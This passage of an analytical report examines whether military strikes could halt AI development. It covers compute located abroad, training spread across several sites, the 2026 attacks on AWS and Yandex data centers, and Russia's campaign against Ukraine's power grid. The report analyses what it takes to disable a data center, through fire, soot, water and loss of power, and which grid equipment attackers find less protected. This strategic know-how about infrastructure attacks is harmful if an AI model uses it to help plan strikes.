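Strikes on the mainland would also miss more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, because it is in other countries. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which the American company Oracle provides for ByteDance. Alibaba and Tencent have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and Chinese customers rent from smaller cloud companies in Asia, Europe and the United States. A whole training run could take place in Johor while its developers worked in Beijing, because the chips exchange data mostly with one another during training. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use compute abroad for large runs, because of the delay in sending data so far, but this isn't very convincing. As one reader replied to ChinaTalk, Chinese rules against sending user data abroad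 are probably a bigger obstacle.

The United States could cut off much of this compute without missiles by ordering Oracle and other American companies to stop serving Chinese customers, though it would first have to know who those customers are. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. Where a Chinese company owns the chips or rents them from a local firm, the United States would have to persuade the host government to shut them down, or attack a country that had no part in the dispute.

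## Training and running AI across many sites

If a developer can divide one job among several sites, destroying any one of them does less damage. Most AI work divides easily. The main exception is pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Since 2025, tests have shown that companies can split even pretraining between distant sites with small losses, at least for models smaller than today's largest.

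### Why one large site is easier

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, in many small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to change every parameter. This list of changes is called the gradient. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients, which keeps the copies identical, and start the next step. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times, and in each step every group has to wait for the slowest one.

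Other methods divide the model itself, and some require chips to exchange data many times within a single step, so the distance between chips matters a lot. Microsoft gave its Fairwater data centers two floors partly to shorten the cables between chips, according to the company's *Infinite scale* (2025). Developers therefore try to keep such exchanges inside one data center and use data parallelism between sites.

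Even data parallelism needs very fast links. Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters at two sites 1,000 kilometers apart, and each step takes 5 seconds of computing. If every number in the gradient takes 16 bits, each site has to send the other 16 terabits per step:

10^12 parameters × 16 bits = 16 × 10^12 bits

If the chips sit idle during the exchange, the speed of the link determines how much of their time is useful:

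| Link between the sites | Time per exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 0.3% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 24% |
| 100 terabits per second | 0.17 seconds | 97% |

The first row is an ordinary business internet connection, which is useless for this purpose. The last row would take two pairs of optical fibers with the equipment that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes. Distance adds little delay here, because a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber and back.

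### Dedicated fiber between campuses

Epoch AI used similar arithmetic to plan a much larger hypothetical run. A 72-trillion-parameter model would be trained on 10 gigawatts of data centers at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. With links of 6,000 terabits per second, each exchange between sites would take about 0.22 seconds, and training would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of what the data centers would cost to build. An attacker would then face 23 sites of a few hundred megawatts each instead of one 10-gigawatt campus.

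This is a calculation, but NVIDIA has tested the method on a smaller scale. It trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, first with all of them at one data center and then with half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart. Training across the two sites ran at more than 96 percent of the single-site speed, partly because NVIDIA sent gradients in pieces while the chips continued to compute. That may be harder with 100,000 chips, because a larger cluster finishes each step faster unless the batch grows too, leaving less time to send gradients during computation.

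NVIDIA's result probably shows what a well-prepared developer can do, rather than what any two data centers could manage. A simulation by the fiber maker Corning, *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), found that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometers can leave chips idle for much longer. *GeoPipe* (2025) points out that many data centers also share their outside links with other traffic, and that long links lose more data. The field trials cited in *MatchRDMA* (2026) covered 100 to 120 kilometers.

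Google has trained its main models across several sites since at least 2023, when it told DCD, a trade publication, that it had done so for the first Gemini Ultra. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google's 2025 technical report, it trained that model family on several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers and averaged gradients at every step. Epoch AI describes the data centers as close together, so this provides little evidence about training over long distances.

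In November 2025 Microsoft announced that a longer link connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire puts at roughly 700 miles apart. The company had added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". That could mean a single pretraining run at both sites, or pretraining at one while the other generates data for it. Microsoft's technical account focuses on moving different kinds of work between sites and gives no efficiency figure for a run that uses both.

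In December 2025, China opened the Future Network Test Facility, also known as the China Environment for Network Innovation, which has 55,000 kilometers of fiber and reaches 40 cities. Project director Liu Yunjie told a state newspaper that the computing centers it connects work together at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single center (Gizmodo 2025).

The demonstration that officials described was a file transfer. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the facility is a place to test new network designs, and it moved 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in 1.6 hours. Tom's Hardware gives the distance as 1,000 kilometers. The average speed works out at 100 gigabits per second:

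(72 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 5,760 seconds = 100 × 10^9 bits per second

At that speed, the trillion-parameter model above would need 160 seconds for every exchange, so the transfer can't be the basis for the 98 percent. NVIDIA's test makes Liu's figure plausible, but without knowing the model, the number of chips and the training method, it is poor evidence that China can train a frontier model across its computing hubs.

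### Training with less communication

A different approach lets sites work separately and merge their results at intervals. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It has four stages:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different data for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
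3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting copy.
4. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the starting copy, and begin again.

Merging every 100 steps cuts communication by a factor of 100. Later versions send the model in pieces during training and use numbers with fewer bits. With 4-bit numbers, training the trillion-parameter model would require exchanging 4 terabits every 500 seconds, or 8 gigabits per second. The ordinary business connection in the first row of the table could carry that.

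But the copies drift apart between merges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the method saves communication at the expense of the merged model's quality. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. The penalty may shrink for bigger models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites experiments in which DiLoCo worked better as models grew and sometimes beat ordinary training.

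Decoupled DiLoCo is the version most relevant to an attack, because its designers wanted training to continue when hardware fails. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divided the chips into groups that never wait for each other. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and a group that has been offline can copy the current model from a healthy one. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight such groups achieved 88 percent of their potential useful work, compared with 58 percent for conventional training, even when it could drop failed chips and carry on.

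Douillard and colleagues also trained models of up to 9 billion parameters with this method and found them about as good as conventionally trained ones. The largest Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 68.0 percent on text tests and 55.3 percent on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 percent for its conventionally trained counterpart. Those models are less than a hundredth the size of the trillion-parameter example. Scattered chip failures are also milder than the sudden loss of several campuses, though *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that training continued in tests after entire groups dropped out.

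Researchers have also trained models over the public internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run, in which volunteers could join and leave freely. The run used a method related to DiLoCo that compresses updates more than 146-fold.

| Run | Parameters | Chips | Links | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2025 | 340 billion | 3,072 at two sites | 21-millisecond round trip | Over 96% of single-site speed |
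| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants with at least 8 each | Internet, 0.5 gigabits per second or less | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | Eight groups in four US regions | 2–5 gigabits per second | About the same speed as at one site |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 112 in 14 groups | Internet | Computing 82.1% of the time |

These percentages measure only lost time, and a run that keeps its chips busy can still produce a worse model than conventional training would have. Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text.

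Training runs over the internet are still tiny by frontier standards. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). That is half the limit in MIRI's draft treaty and roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. Epoch AI found that internet training was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, but doubts that volunteers will collect enough chips to catch up this decade. A government or large company that already controls many data centers wouldn't have that problem. It could use a method like the one proposed in *DiLoCoX* (2025), which is designed to train models above 100 billion parameters over slow links.

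### Work that spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining and needs much less communication between sites. The model attempts a set of problems many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the chip time. The sites that generate them need a recent copy of the weights, but they don't have to exchange gradients, and they send back only text and scores. The copy can be two to five updates old, so the sites can keep working while a new one arrives.

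In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's 32-billion-parameter training run, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model, so about 80 percent of the compute could be away from the training site. *TensorHub* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, with training in one data center and generation in another. Each generating chip waited 7.8 seconds for new weights with a simple transfer method. A better method cut the wait to 2.5 seconds for the first pair of chips, and the rest copied the weights from that pair in about 0.45 seconds.

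Experiments are even easier to spread across sites. A developer comparing fifty ideas can test each one at a different site, as long as each experiment fits at its site.

Serving users requires almost no contact between sites, because each copy of a model can answer requests independently. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and one 72-chip rack at a Fairwater site has more than 14 terabytes of shared memory. A developer could therefore keep a model running in any suitable data center with a few racks, though for fewer users.

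AI projects should depend less on any one site as developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning and data generation. Epoch AI expects these two tasks to take up much of the compute in a future 10-gigawatt project, and treats pure pretraining as the worst case for dispersal.

### What happens if the largest site is lost

Destroying the largest site would probably stop a pretraining run that was using it. Whether it would stop the project depends on what the developer has elsewhere.

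Losing the half-trained model would be the worst outcome, but a developer could easily avoid it by copying the run's saved progress to another site. The saved progress takes up about three times as much data as the model itself, or 6 terabytes in the trillion-parameter example. Copying it would take 80 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

Suppose a developer has 40 percent of its compute at one large site, where a pretraining run has 100 days left. The other 60 percent is at six equal sites that serve users and run experiments. An attack destroys the large site, and the developer moves the run to the others:

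| Compute used after the attack | Days to finish over fast fiber (4% loss) | Days to finish with DiLoCo (1.5-fold penalty) |
|---|---|---|
| All six surviving sites | 69 | 100 |
| Three of the six | 139 | 200 |

If the developer gave up all its other work, it could finish on time or even early, not counting the time needed to move the run. The move could take a long time if the developer had never trained across those sites before. Even if an attacker destroyed the large site and five of the six others, the run could still finish in 400 days at the last one. In this example, one successful attack delays the run by a few weeks to a few months, and delaying it by most of a year requires destroying six of the seven sites.

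Developers may be less prepared for dispersal than this assumes. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to run and have fewer points of failure, and to split pretraining across sites only when they can't get enough power in one place. An attack would delay a project longer if its developer hadn't prepared for dispersal. Public threats to bomb large data centers would give developers another reason to prepare.

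Low-communication training could matter more in China, where fewer sites can hold a large run. Matching a campus with 100,000 H100e would take about 13 clusters the size of the one Chongqing plans, or about 20 if the method required 1.5 times as much compute. Chinese developers would also have to combine different kinds of chips. Douillard and colleagues succeeded in doing this with two generations of Google chips, but Nvidia and Huawei chips differ more. A frontier run on 20 small clusters would also be far larger than any published test of the method. If it worked, an attacker would have to find and destroy most of the 20 clusters instead of one campus.

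## What it has taken to disable a data center

The size of a strike depends on the number of sites and on what it takes to disable each one. Before 2026 physical attacks on data centers were rare, so there was little evidence of what it takes. That year Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, the United States struck one in Iran, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's.

An attack that "takes out" a data center can have one of three outcomes. It may only interrupt the work, for example by cutting off the power. The machines are intact, and the owner can switch them back on within hours or weeks. It may do lasting damage, so that the owner has to repair part of the building or replace some equipment, which usually takes months. Or it may destroy the site, so that the owner has to rebuild it and fill it with new machines. News reports often don't distinguish between these outcomes,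 and the owner may not know which one it faces for the first few weeks.

### Amazon in the Gulf

Iran first hit data centers run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), on March 1, the second day of the Iran war. AWS initially said that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A day later it blamed drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). Drones had directly hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another had landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes the same AWS statement about drones, which is better evidence than the headline.

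AWS didn't say how many drones reached its buildings. The UAE had intercepted more than 2,800 Iranian missiles and drones by May 10, so the drones that hit data centers were a tiny part of the campaign.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centers, far enough from the other zones that one accident shouldn't affect two of them. On March 2, two of the three UAE zones had serious problems and the third was working normally. A month later, an internal memo described one zone in the UAE and one in Bahrain as "hard down" and others as impaired but functioning, according to *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026). The article also reported that Iran had hit the sites in both countries several times by then. An attack on April 1 started a fire in Bahrain.

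Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again on July 21, this time with missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported Iran's claim that cruise missiles had destroyed the company's main data hub there. Amazon declined to comment. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article, cites satellite images that show extensive damage, which supports part of the claim but doesn't prove the hub was destroyed. The article dates the first attack on the site to April 30, which can't have been the first in Bahrain because AWS had reported damage there on March 2.

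On September 15, AWS said that it could not recover data from one of its UAE zones if customers had stored it only there. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the whole Bahrain region as effectively offline. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that recovery was still incomplete in the other two UAE zones, including the one that had worked normally on March 2. AWS said it was replacing equipment but gave no date for restoring service.

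Some of these sites therefore stayed out of normal service for more than six months. That delay reflects more than repair time. In the spring Amazon had told employees to give both regions low priority, and it had little reason to install expensive servers where Iran might hit them again. For the same reason, the threat of further attacks could prolong an outage even if none followed.

### Yandex and Sberbank in Russia

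Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and a large cloud business, had six major data centers in Russia. Ukrainian drones hit three of them in four days, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The following week Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

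| Date (October 2026) | Site | Reported damage | AI supercomputers at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire, complete shutdown | Two |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled | None |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown | One |
| Week of 12 | Sberbank | Extent unclear; site unfinished | None known |

Accounts differ on how badly Ukraine damaged the Kaluga data center. The Council on Foreign Relations article says that drones "took out" all three Yandex sites. Yandex said only that the attack had completely disabled several modules, or sections, of the data center, as quoted in Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). Yandex's account is more specific and probably closer to the truth, but the company was still assessing the damage and had a motive to play it down, since its shares fell about 4 percent on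 the news.

Sources disagree more sharply about whether the attacks damaged the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train its language models. Four computing specialists in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) were convinced that the attacks had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity, and the article concluded that fire and smoke had probably harmed all three machines. Eleven days later, Yandex said that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places. Yandex could inspect the machines, while the specialists were reasoning from the fires and the type of cooling. But Yandex also had customers and investors to reassure, and it said in The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) that the machines were not yet back online.

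If Yandex is right, the attacks disabled two buildings but only temporarily stopped the most valuable machines inside them. Chips can survive damage to the building around them, and an owner who gets them out needs only another place with enough power and cooling. Yandex moved its three supercomputers within 18 days of the first attack.

They were small by the standards of frontier AI, however. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) gives their combined speed as 50.36 petaflops, or 50.36 × 10^15 operations per second, on the 64-bit numbers that supercomputer rankings use. They run on Nvidia A100 chips, an older model than the H100, with a peak speed of 19.5 trillion such operations per second:

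(50.36 × 10^15) ÷ (19.5 × 10^12) ≈ 2,600 chips

The real number is higher, because chips don't reach their peak speed in practice. An A100 equals roughly a third of an H100e, so the three machines together had about 1,000 H100e. A hypothetical campus with 500 megawatts of IT power would have about 500 times as many.

Yandex restored most of its services within about a month, long before it could have repaired the sites. By November 12 it had also opened new cloud zones at undisclosed locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The nearly 3 percent of data that was lost belonged to customers who had no backups on the platform.

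### How limited hits caused wide damage

A data center is full of equipment that fails if it gets wet, dirty or hot, or loses power, so an explosion can stop the servers without reaching them. In the Gulf, AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from putting out fires. The near miss in Bahrain impaired a zone.

These causes do different amounts of damage. A loss of power interrupts the work but may leave the servers unharmed. Water can ruin equipment that the fire never reached. A power failure may also explain some of what happened in Vladimir. The Insider reported that Russia's veterinary agency, whose systems went into emergency mode after the attack, blamed an outage in the Vladimir region. Yandex has confirmed that the site shut down, but that isn't enough to determine how much of the equipment inside was damaged.

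Smoke can damage servers that the fire doesn't reach. Yandex cools many of its servers with outside air, which fans draw through filters and blow past the machines. During a fire, this air can carry soot onto the circuit boards. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so particles can bridge the closely spaced contacts on a board and cause short circuits. Other products of the fire corrode the metal. How much smoke gets in depends on the filters, so two halls with similar fires might end up in very different condition.

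Many new AI data centers remove most of the heat with liquid instead of air, because the latest chips produce too much for air alone. The liquid circulates through pipes to metal plates attached to the chips, so the hall needs much less outside air. The specialists in Meduza's article expected liquid-cooled equipment to be better protected in a fire. Yandex had begun installing it in the summer of 2026 but had probably not finished.

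This is a reasonable expectation, but nobody has published evidence of how a large liquid-cooled hall fares in an attack. Liquid cooling doesn't prevent a roof from collapsing or keep the electricity on, and many liquid-cooled halls still use some air to cool the rest of the server. Yandex's own design passes heat from the liquid to the air in the room. If the specialists are right, liquid cooling will mainly limit how far damage spreads beyond the part of the building that a weapon hits. An attacker who hoped that one fire would ruin a whole hall would then need more weapons to ruin it.

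### How long repairs take

The most widely quoted estimate for Yandex is six months, from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, but news reports have changed its meaning. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) describes it as the time needed for full repair. In The Insider's more detailed account, one industry source told Kommersant that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive. Workers would then have to install and test it, so full repair could take longer. But the equipment could also arrive sooner, and Yandex could shorten the wait by buying from several suppliers. Yandex gave no timetable.

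Recovery time depends mostly on what the owner has to replace. The specialists in Meduza's article thought that cleaning soot from equipment could take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. The estimate for chips reflects Russia's situation. Export controls have cut it off from the newest American chips, and it would struggle to replace even its old A100s. An American company could order new chips legally but would have to compete with other buyers. A Chinese company's recovery time would depend on how many chips Huawei could make and how many the United States was willing to sell.

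Buildings take a long time to replace as well. World Economic Forum's *Geo-Economics and Politics* (2026) attributes slow recovery to construction times, shortages of parts, and the difficulty of testing new power and cooling systems. It cites an average American construction cost of $11.7 million per megawatt, within a range of $9.3 million to $15 million. For the hypothetical 500-megawatt campus, this gives:

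500 megawatts × $11.7 million = $5.85 billion

Epoch AI's cost model gives a similar figure, not counting the $13 billion for servers and networks. Rebuilding after a fire that ruined a tenth of the campus would therefore cost about $2 billion if the chips were lost, but about $600 million if the owner could save them.

Money is unlikely to be the main limit on recovery for the largest companies. Amazon planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure, but six months after the first attack it still had no date for restoring its Gulf regions.

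Sberbank's data center was still under construction, and no one has reported that it lost any working computers. The damage therefore doesn't reduce Russia's installed compute, but it may postpone the capacity that the bank expected to add. In a country adding compute as fast as the United States is, postponing a large new campus could matter as much as destroying an old one.

### The redundancy threshold

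Cloud companies expect to lose a data center from time to time, to a fire or a flood for instance, and keep enough spare capacity at other sites to take over. Above some number of losses, the surviving sites can no longer carry the load. If a company has *n* equal sites and loses *k* of them, the rest can do all the work only if the sites were, on average, using no more than this share of their capacity beforehand:

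maximum use = (n − k) ÷ n

| Sites lost | Maximum use with six sites | Maximum use with three sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | None left |

According to Meduza, Yandex regularly rehearsed losing a data center by shutting down one of its six and shifting the work to the other five. In October it lost two sites completely and part of a third, and its cloud platform went into emergency mode after the third strike. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that Yandex had run out of spare capacity. Customers could no longer freely rent more machines, and Yandex advised them to arrange backup capacity with its competitors.

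The sites differed in size, so the table can't show exactly where Yandex's limit was. The rehearsals didn't prevent all disruption below that limit, since even the first strike caused widespread outages. Losing Sasovo made an entire cloud zone unavailable, and customers had to move their work to the other zones.

Amazon lost two zones in the UAE at once on the first day. Many customers had planned to switch to another zone in the same region if one failed, but TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the double loss made those plans fail. Most could recover only by moving to other regions. Mike Chapple, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, says in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) that losing one Amazon data center would usually matter little, but losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity for all the work.

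A strike large enough to disable data centers can do much more harm than their share of national capacity suggests. The Russian data centers that Ukraine hit in October held only about 11 percent of the country's capacity, according to The Moscow Times. The damage spread widely because many banks, shops and news sites relied on the same company.

AI training probably has no such threshold, because a developer that loses some of its chips can drop other work to protect its most important run. Losing a third or fourth site would therefore not cause that run to collapse suddenly, though it might cause a sudden collapse in other services the public uses that had been running on the same machines.

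### What may not apply to a gigawatt campus

Kaluga was Yandex's largest data center, but its grid connection was only 49 megawatts, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026), and its full design called for 63. A gigawatt campus draws about 20 times as much power as that connection could supply. If the campus had ten separate 100-megawatt buildings, a fire that ruined one would disable about twice as much capacity as Kaluga could use, and the other nine could keep running as long as they had power and cooling. The drones that closed Sasovo might disable no more than one of those buildings.

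Surviving chips from a very large campus would also be harder to move, so the Russian case may understate the delay in getting them running again. Yandex had to find room for about 1,000 H100e, which some existing data centers could hold. Hundreds of thousands of H100e need hundreds of megawatts, and an owner is unlikely to have that much spare power elsewhere. If an attack wrecked the campus's buildings but spared the chips, most of the chips might sit in storage for months.

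Iran and Ukraine could also benefit from disruption alone. Iran wanted to harm the Gulf states and an American military contractor, and Ukraine was retaliating for attacks on its own data centers. A few days of failed payments served those purposes. A government trying to stop an AI project would need to keep the chips out of use for months or years, and neither country has shown that its attacks disabled a large AI cluster for that long.

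The difficulty of a strike also depends on distance. The Gulf sites are across the water from Iran, and the Yandex sites are within several hundred kilometers of Ukraine, close enough for fairly cheap drones. Most large American campuses are thousands of kilometers from China, and weapons with that range are scarcer and more expensive. China's inland sites are closer to American forces in Asia, but an attacker would first have to get past Chinese air defenses.

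Those defenses might offer less protection than they appear to. Russia is a nuclear-armed great power with extensive air defenses, yet Ukraine hit three of one company's six main data centers in four days. But by then Russia had been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, and it also had refineries, airfields and weapons factories to protect.

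## What Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid show about cutting off electricity

An attacker might be able to shut down a data center by cutting off its electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues put attacks on data centers and attacks on their power plants at the same level of their escalation ladder. Russia's air campaign against Ukraine's power grid, which began in October 2022 and is now in its fifth winter, is the longest modern test of attacking a country's power supply. It has caused severe power shortages but hasn't kept the grid shut down.

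### The campaign from 2022 to 2026

Ukraine started the war with far more generating capacity than it needed. Before 2022 it had about 38 gigawatts of dispatchable capacity (plants that can be turned up or down on demand), according to the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security*. Peak winter demand is now about 18 gigawatts. Ukraine lost 19 gigawatts in the first year of the war, partly because Russian ground troops captured power plants, including the six-gigawatt Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. An attacker using only missiles could not have done that.

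| Period | Main energy targets | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to March 2023 | High-voltage substations, some power plants | Outages across the country |
| March to August 2024 | Power plants | About 9 GW of capacity destroyed |
| Autumn 2024 to summer 2025 | The grid, then gas facilities | Longer blackouts, more gas imports |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | Power plants, the grid, heating | About 9 GW of capacity lost |
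| September 2026 onward | Substations and power plants | Over 800 pieces of equipment damaged by October 30 |

In the first winter, Russia concentrated its attacks on the substations that connect the national grid (Global Rift, *The War on the Grid*, 2026). In 2024 it turned to power plants. UN monitors counted nine waves of attacks between March 22 and August 31 that year, and by June, 73 percent of Ukraine's thermal generating units were out of operation.

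Attacks on Ukraine's grid caused sudden outages that often affected millions of people, while damage to power plants led to long periods of rationing, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026). Attacks on the grid can also idle undamaged power plants. On February 7, 2026, Russia attacked substations and cut Ukraine's nuclear output by about half without hitting a reactor, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's worst attack on substations halves Ukraine's nuclear power output*.

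Russia's attacks on gas infrastructure in 2025 had less effect on electricity. Green Deal Ukraina's *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* estimated that Ukraine could make up for that October's damage by importing more gas. It also cited an unconfirmed report that 95 percent of production capacity was working again by mid-November.

Russia has used more weapons in its attacks over time. One attack in late August 2024 involved more than 200 missiles and drones, which the IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* (2024) called unprecedented. On November 3, 2026, Russia launched 365 weapons, including 76 missiles, and stopped generation at three thermal power plants (Culverwell, *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*, 2026). The IEA's *Energy System Resilience* reports 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones in 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure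 in 2025. Those weapon totals are so high that they may include launches at every kind of target in Ukraine.

Air defenses reduced the damage but couldn't prevent it. In a drone-only attack on the Odesa region in February 2026, Ukraine stopped 110 of 125 drones, or 88 percent, but 95,000 people still lost power, according to JURIST's *Russia attacks on Ukraine energy grid cause severe harm, Amnesty Intentional says* (2026). Ballistic missiles are much harder to intercept, so the share of weapons that get through depends heavily on the mix used.

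Ukrainian households went without electricity for 1,951 hours in 2025, about 22 percent of the year. In mid-January 2026 the country needed 18 gigawatts and could supply about 11. Parts of Kyiv had no power for 17 hours a day or more. At one point Kyiv residents got one and a half to two hours of electricity a day, according to Ukraine's Energy Ministry.

### How Ukraine kept the grid running

*Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Ukraine's power system avoided collapse in the winter of 2025–26 but remained highly vulnerable. Spare capacity from the Soviet era helped, and so did a fall in demand, caused partly by the wartime destruction or closure of many factories. When supply still fell short, operators cut off customers in rotation, which kept the rest of the system stable.

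Repairs mattered more as the spare capacity disappeared. According to the IEA, crews had to restore equipment faster than Russia could destroy it. Companies that kept their own engineers and had spare parts on site could start repairs at once. In Racurs' *Россияне изменили тактику ударов по электроподстанциям* (2026), an executive of the grid operator, Ukrenergo, said crews can fix much of the damage within two or three hours if Russia doesn't strike again. That presumably means restoring service by switching to other equipment or making simple repairs, since rebuilding a power plant takes far longer.

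Ukraine could also import up to 2 gigawatts from the European Union, about a ninth of its peak demand. Neither the United States nor China could import a comparable share of its electricity. But both have far more internal connections and could send power from regions the attacker had spared.

Small generators have survived better than large ones. The IEA reports that Russia damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralized generating capacity but only 7 percent of its distributed capacity, which includes rooftop solar panels and small gas generators. Russia had less reason to fire a missile at a small generator, and newer units don't appear on the old maps that Russian planners inherited, so the difference doesn't show that small generators are harder to destroy. The same two advantages might protect small AI sites, at least until those sites held enough of the remaining compute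 to be worth attacking.

### Which protection worked

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity, and the largest ones, at high-voltage substations, are expensive and slow to replace. Ukraine has protected some of its energy equipment at three levels:

- **Level 1** uses sandbags, wire cages full of stone and similar barriers against fragments and debris.
- **Level 2** adds reinforced concrete around the equipment and electronic defenses against drones.
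- **Level 3** puts equipment underground or in shelters that can withstand a direct missile strike.

In tests, the first two levels of protection reduced damage from indirect hits by about 50 percent, according to the IEA. Wartime experience is consistent with this. Ukrenergo's head at the time said such protection had saved at least half of the objects it covered in one series of attacks, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrenergo saves half of its substation equipment through passive protection*. Some of those objects might have survived without it.

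By October 30, 2026, Ukraine had 235 transformers with Level 2 protection. Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal said that a ballistic missile had hit a protected object only once, according to ForUA's *Російські атаки пошкодили понад 800 одиниць обладнання на енергооб'єктах* (2026). This is limited evidence that the concrete works, because a shelter that hasn't been hit hasn't been tested. A member of parliament's energy committee said in November that only a third of Ukrenergo's transformers had concrete protection, according to Texty.org.ua's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026).

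Ukraine has built little at Level 3, which is slow and expensive to add to existing substations, but the two cheaper levels seem to have changed Russia's behavior. *Russia changes tactics against Ukraine's grid to drag out repairs* (Katola, 2026) reports that Russia now attacks less protected equipment in the same substations, and that replacements for this equipment also take a long time to arrive. Hardening the most valuable part of a site therefore helped, but the site still couldn't work without its other parts.

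### Why the damage accumulated

Each year Ukraine repaired much of the damage, and then Russia attacked again. Ukraine reportedly had 17.6 gigawatts back in service before the winter of 2025–26 and less than 10 afterward, according to *Ukraine's Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead*. That drop is consistent with the 9-gigawatt loss Shmyhal reported for the same winter, along with damage to 1,613 energy facilities (Черненко, 2026, *Из-за обстрелов России Украина потеряла 9 ГВт генерации*). The 9 gigawatts lost in 2024 were separate, though some plants may be in both totals because Russia hit them again after repairs.

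In June 2026 the UN concluded that Ukraine could not fully restore its generating capacity by the next winter. Ukrenergo's chief executive warned that even in July and August, renewed attacks during a heat wave could cause outages of up to five hours a day, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine could face 5 hours of daily power outages* (2026).

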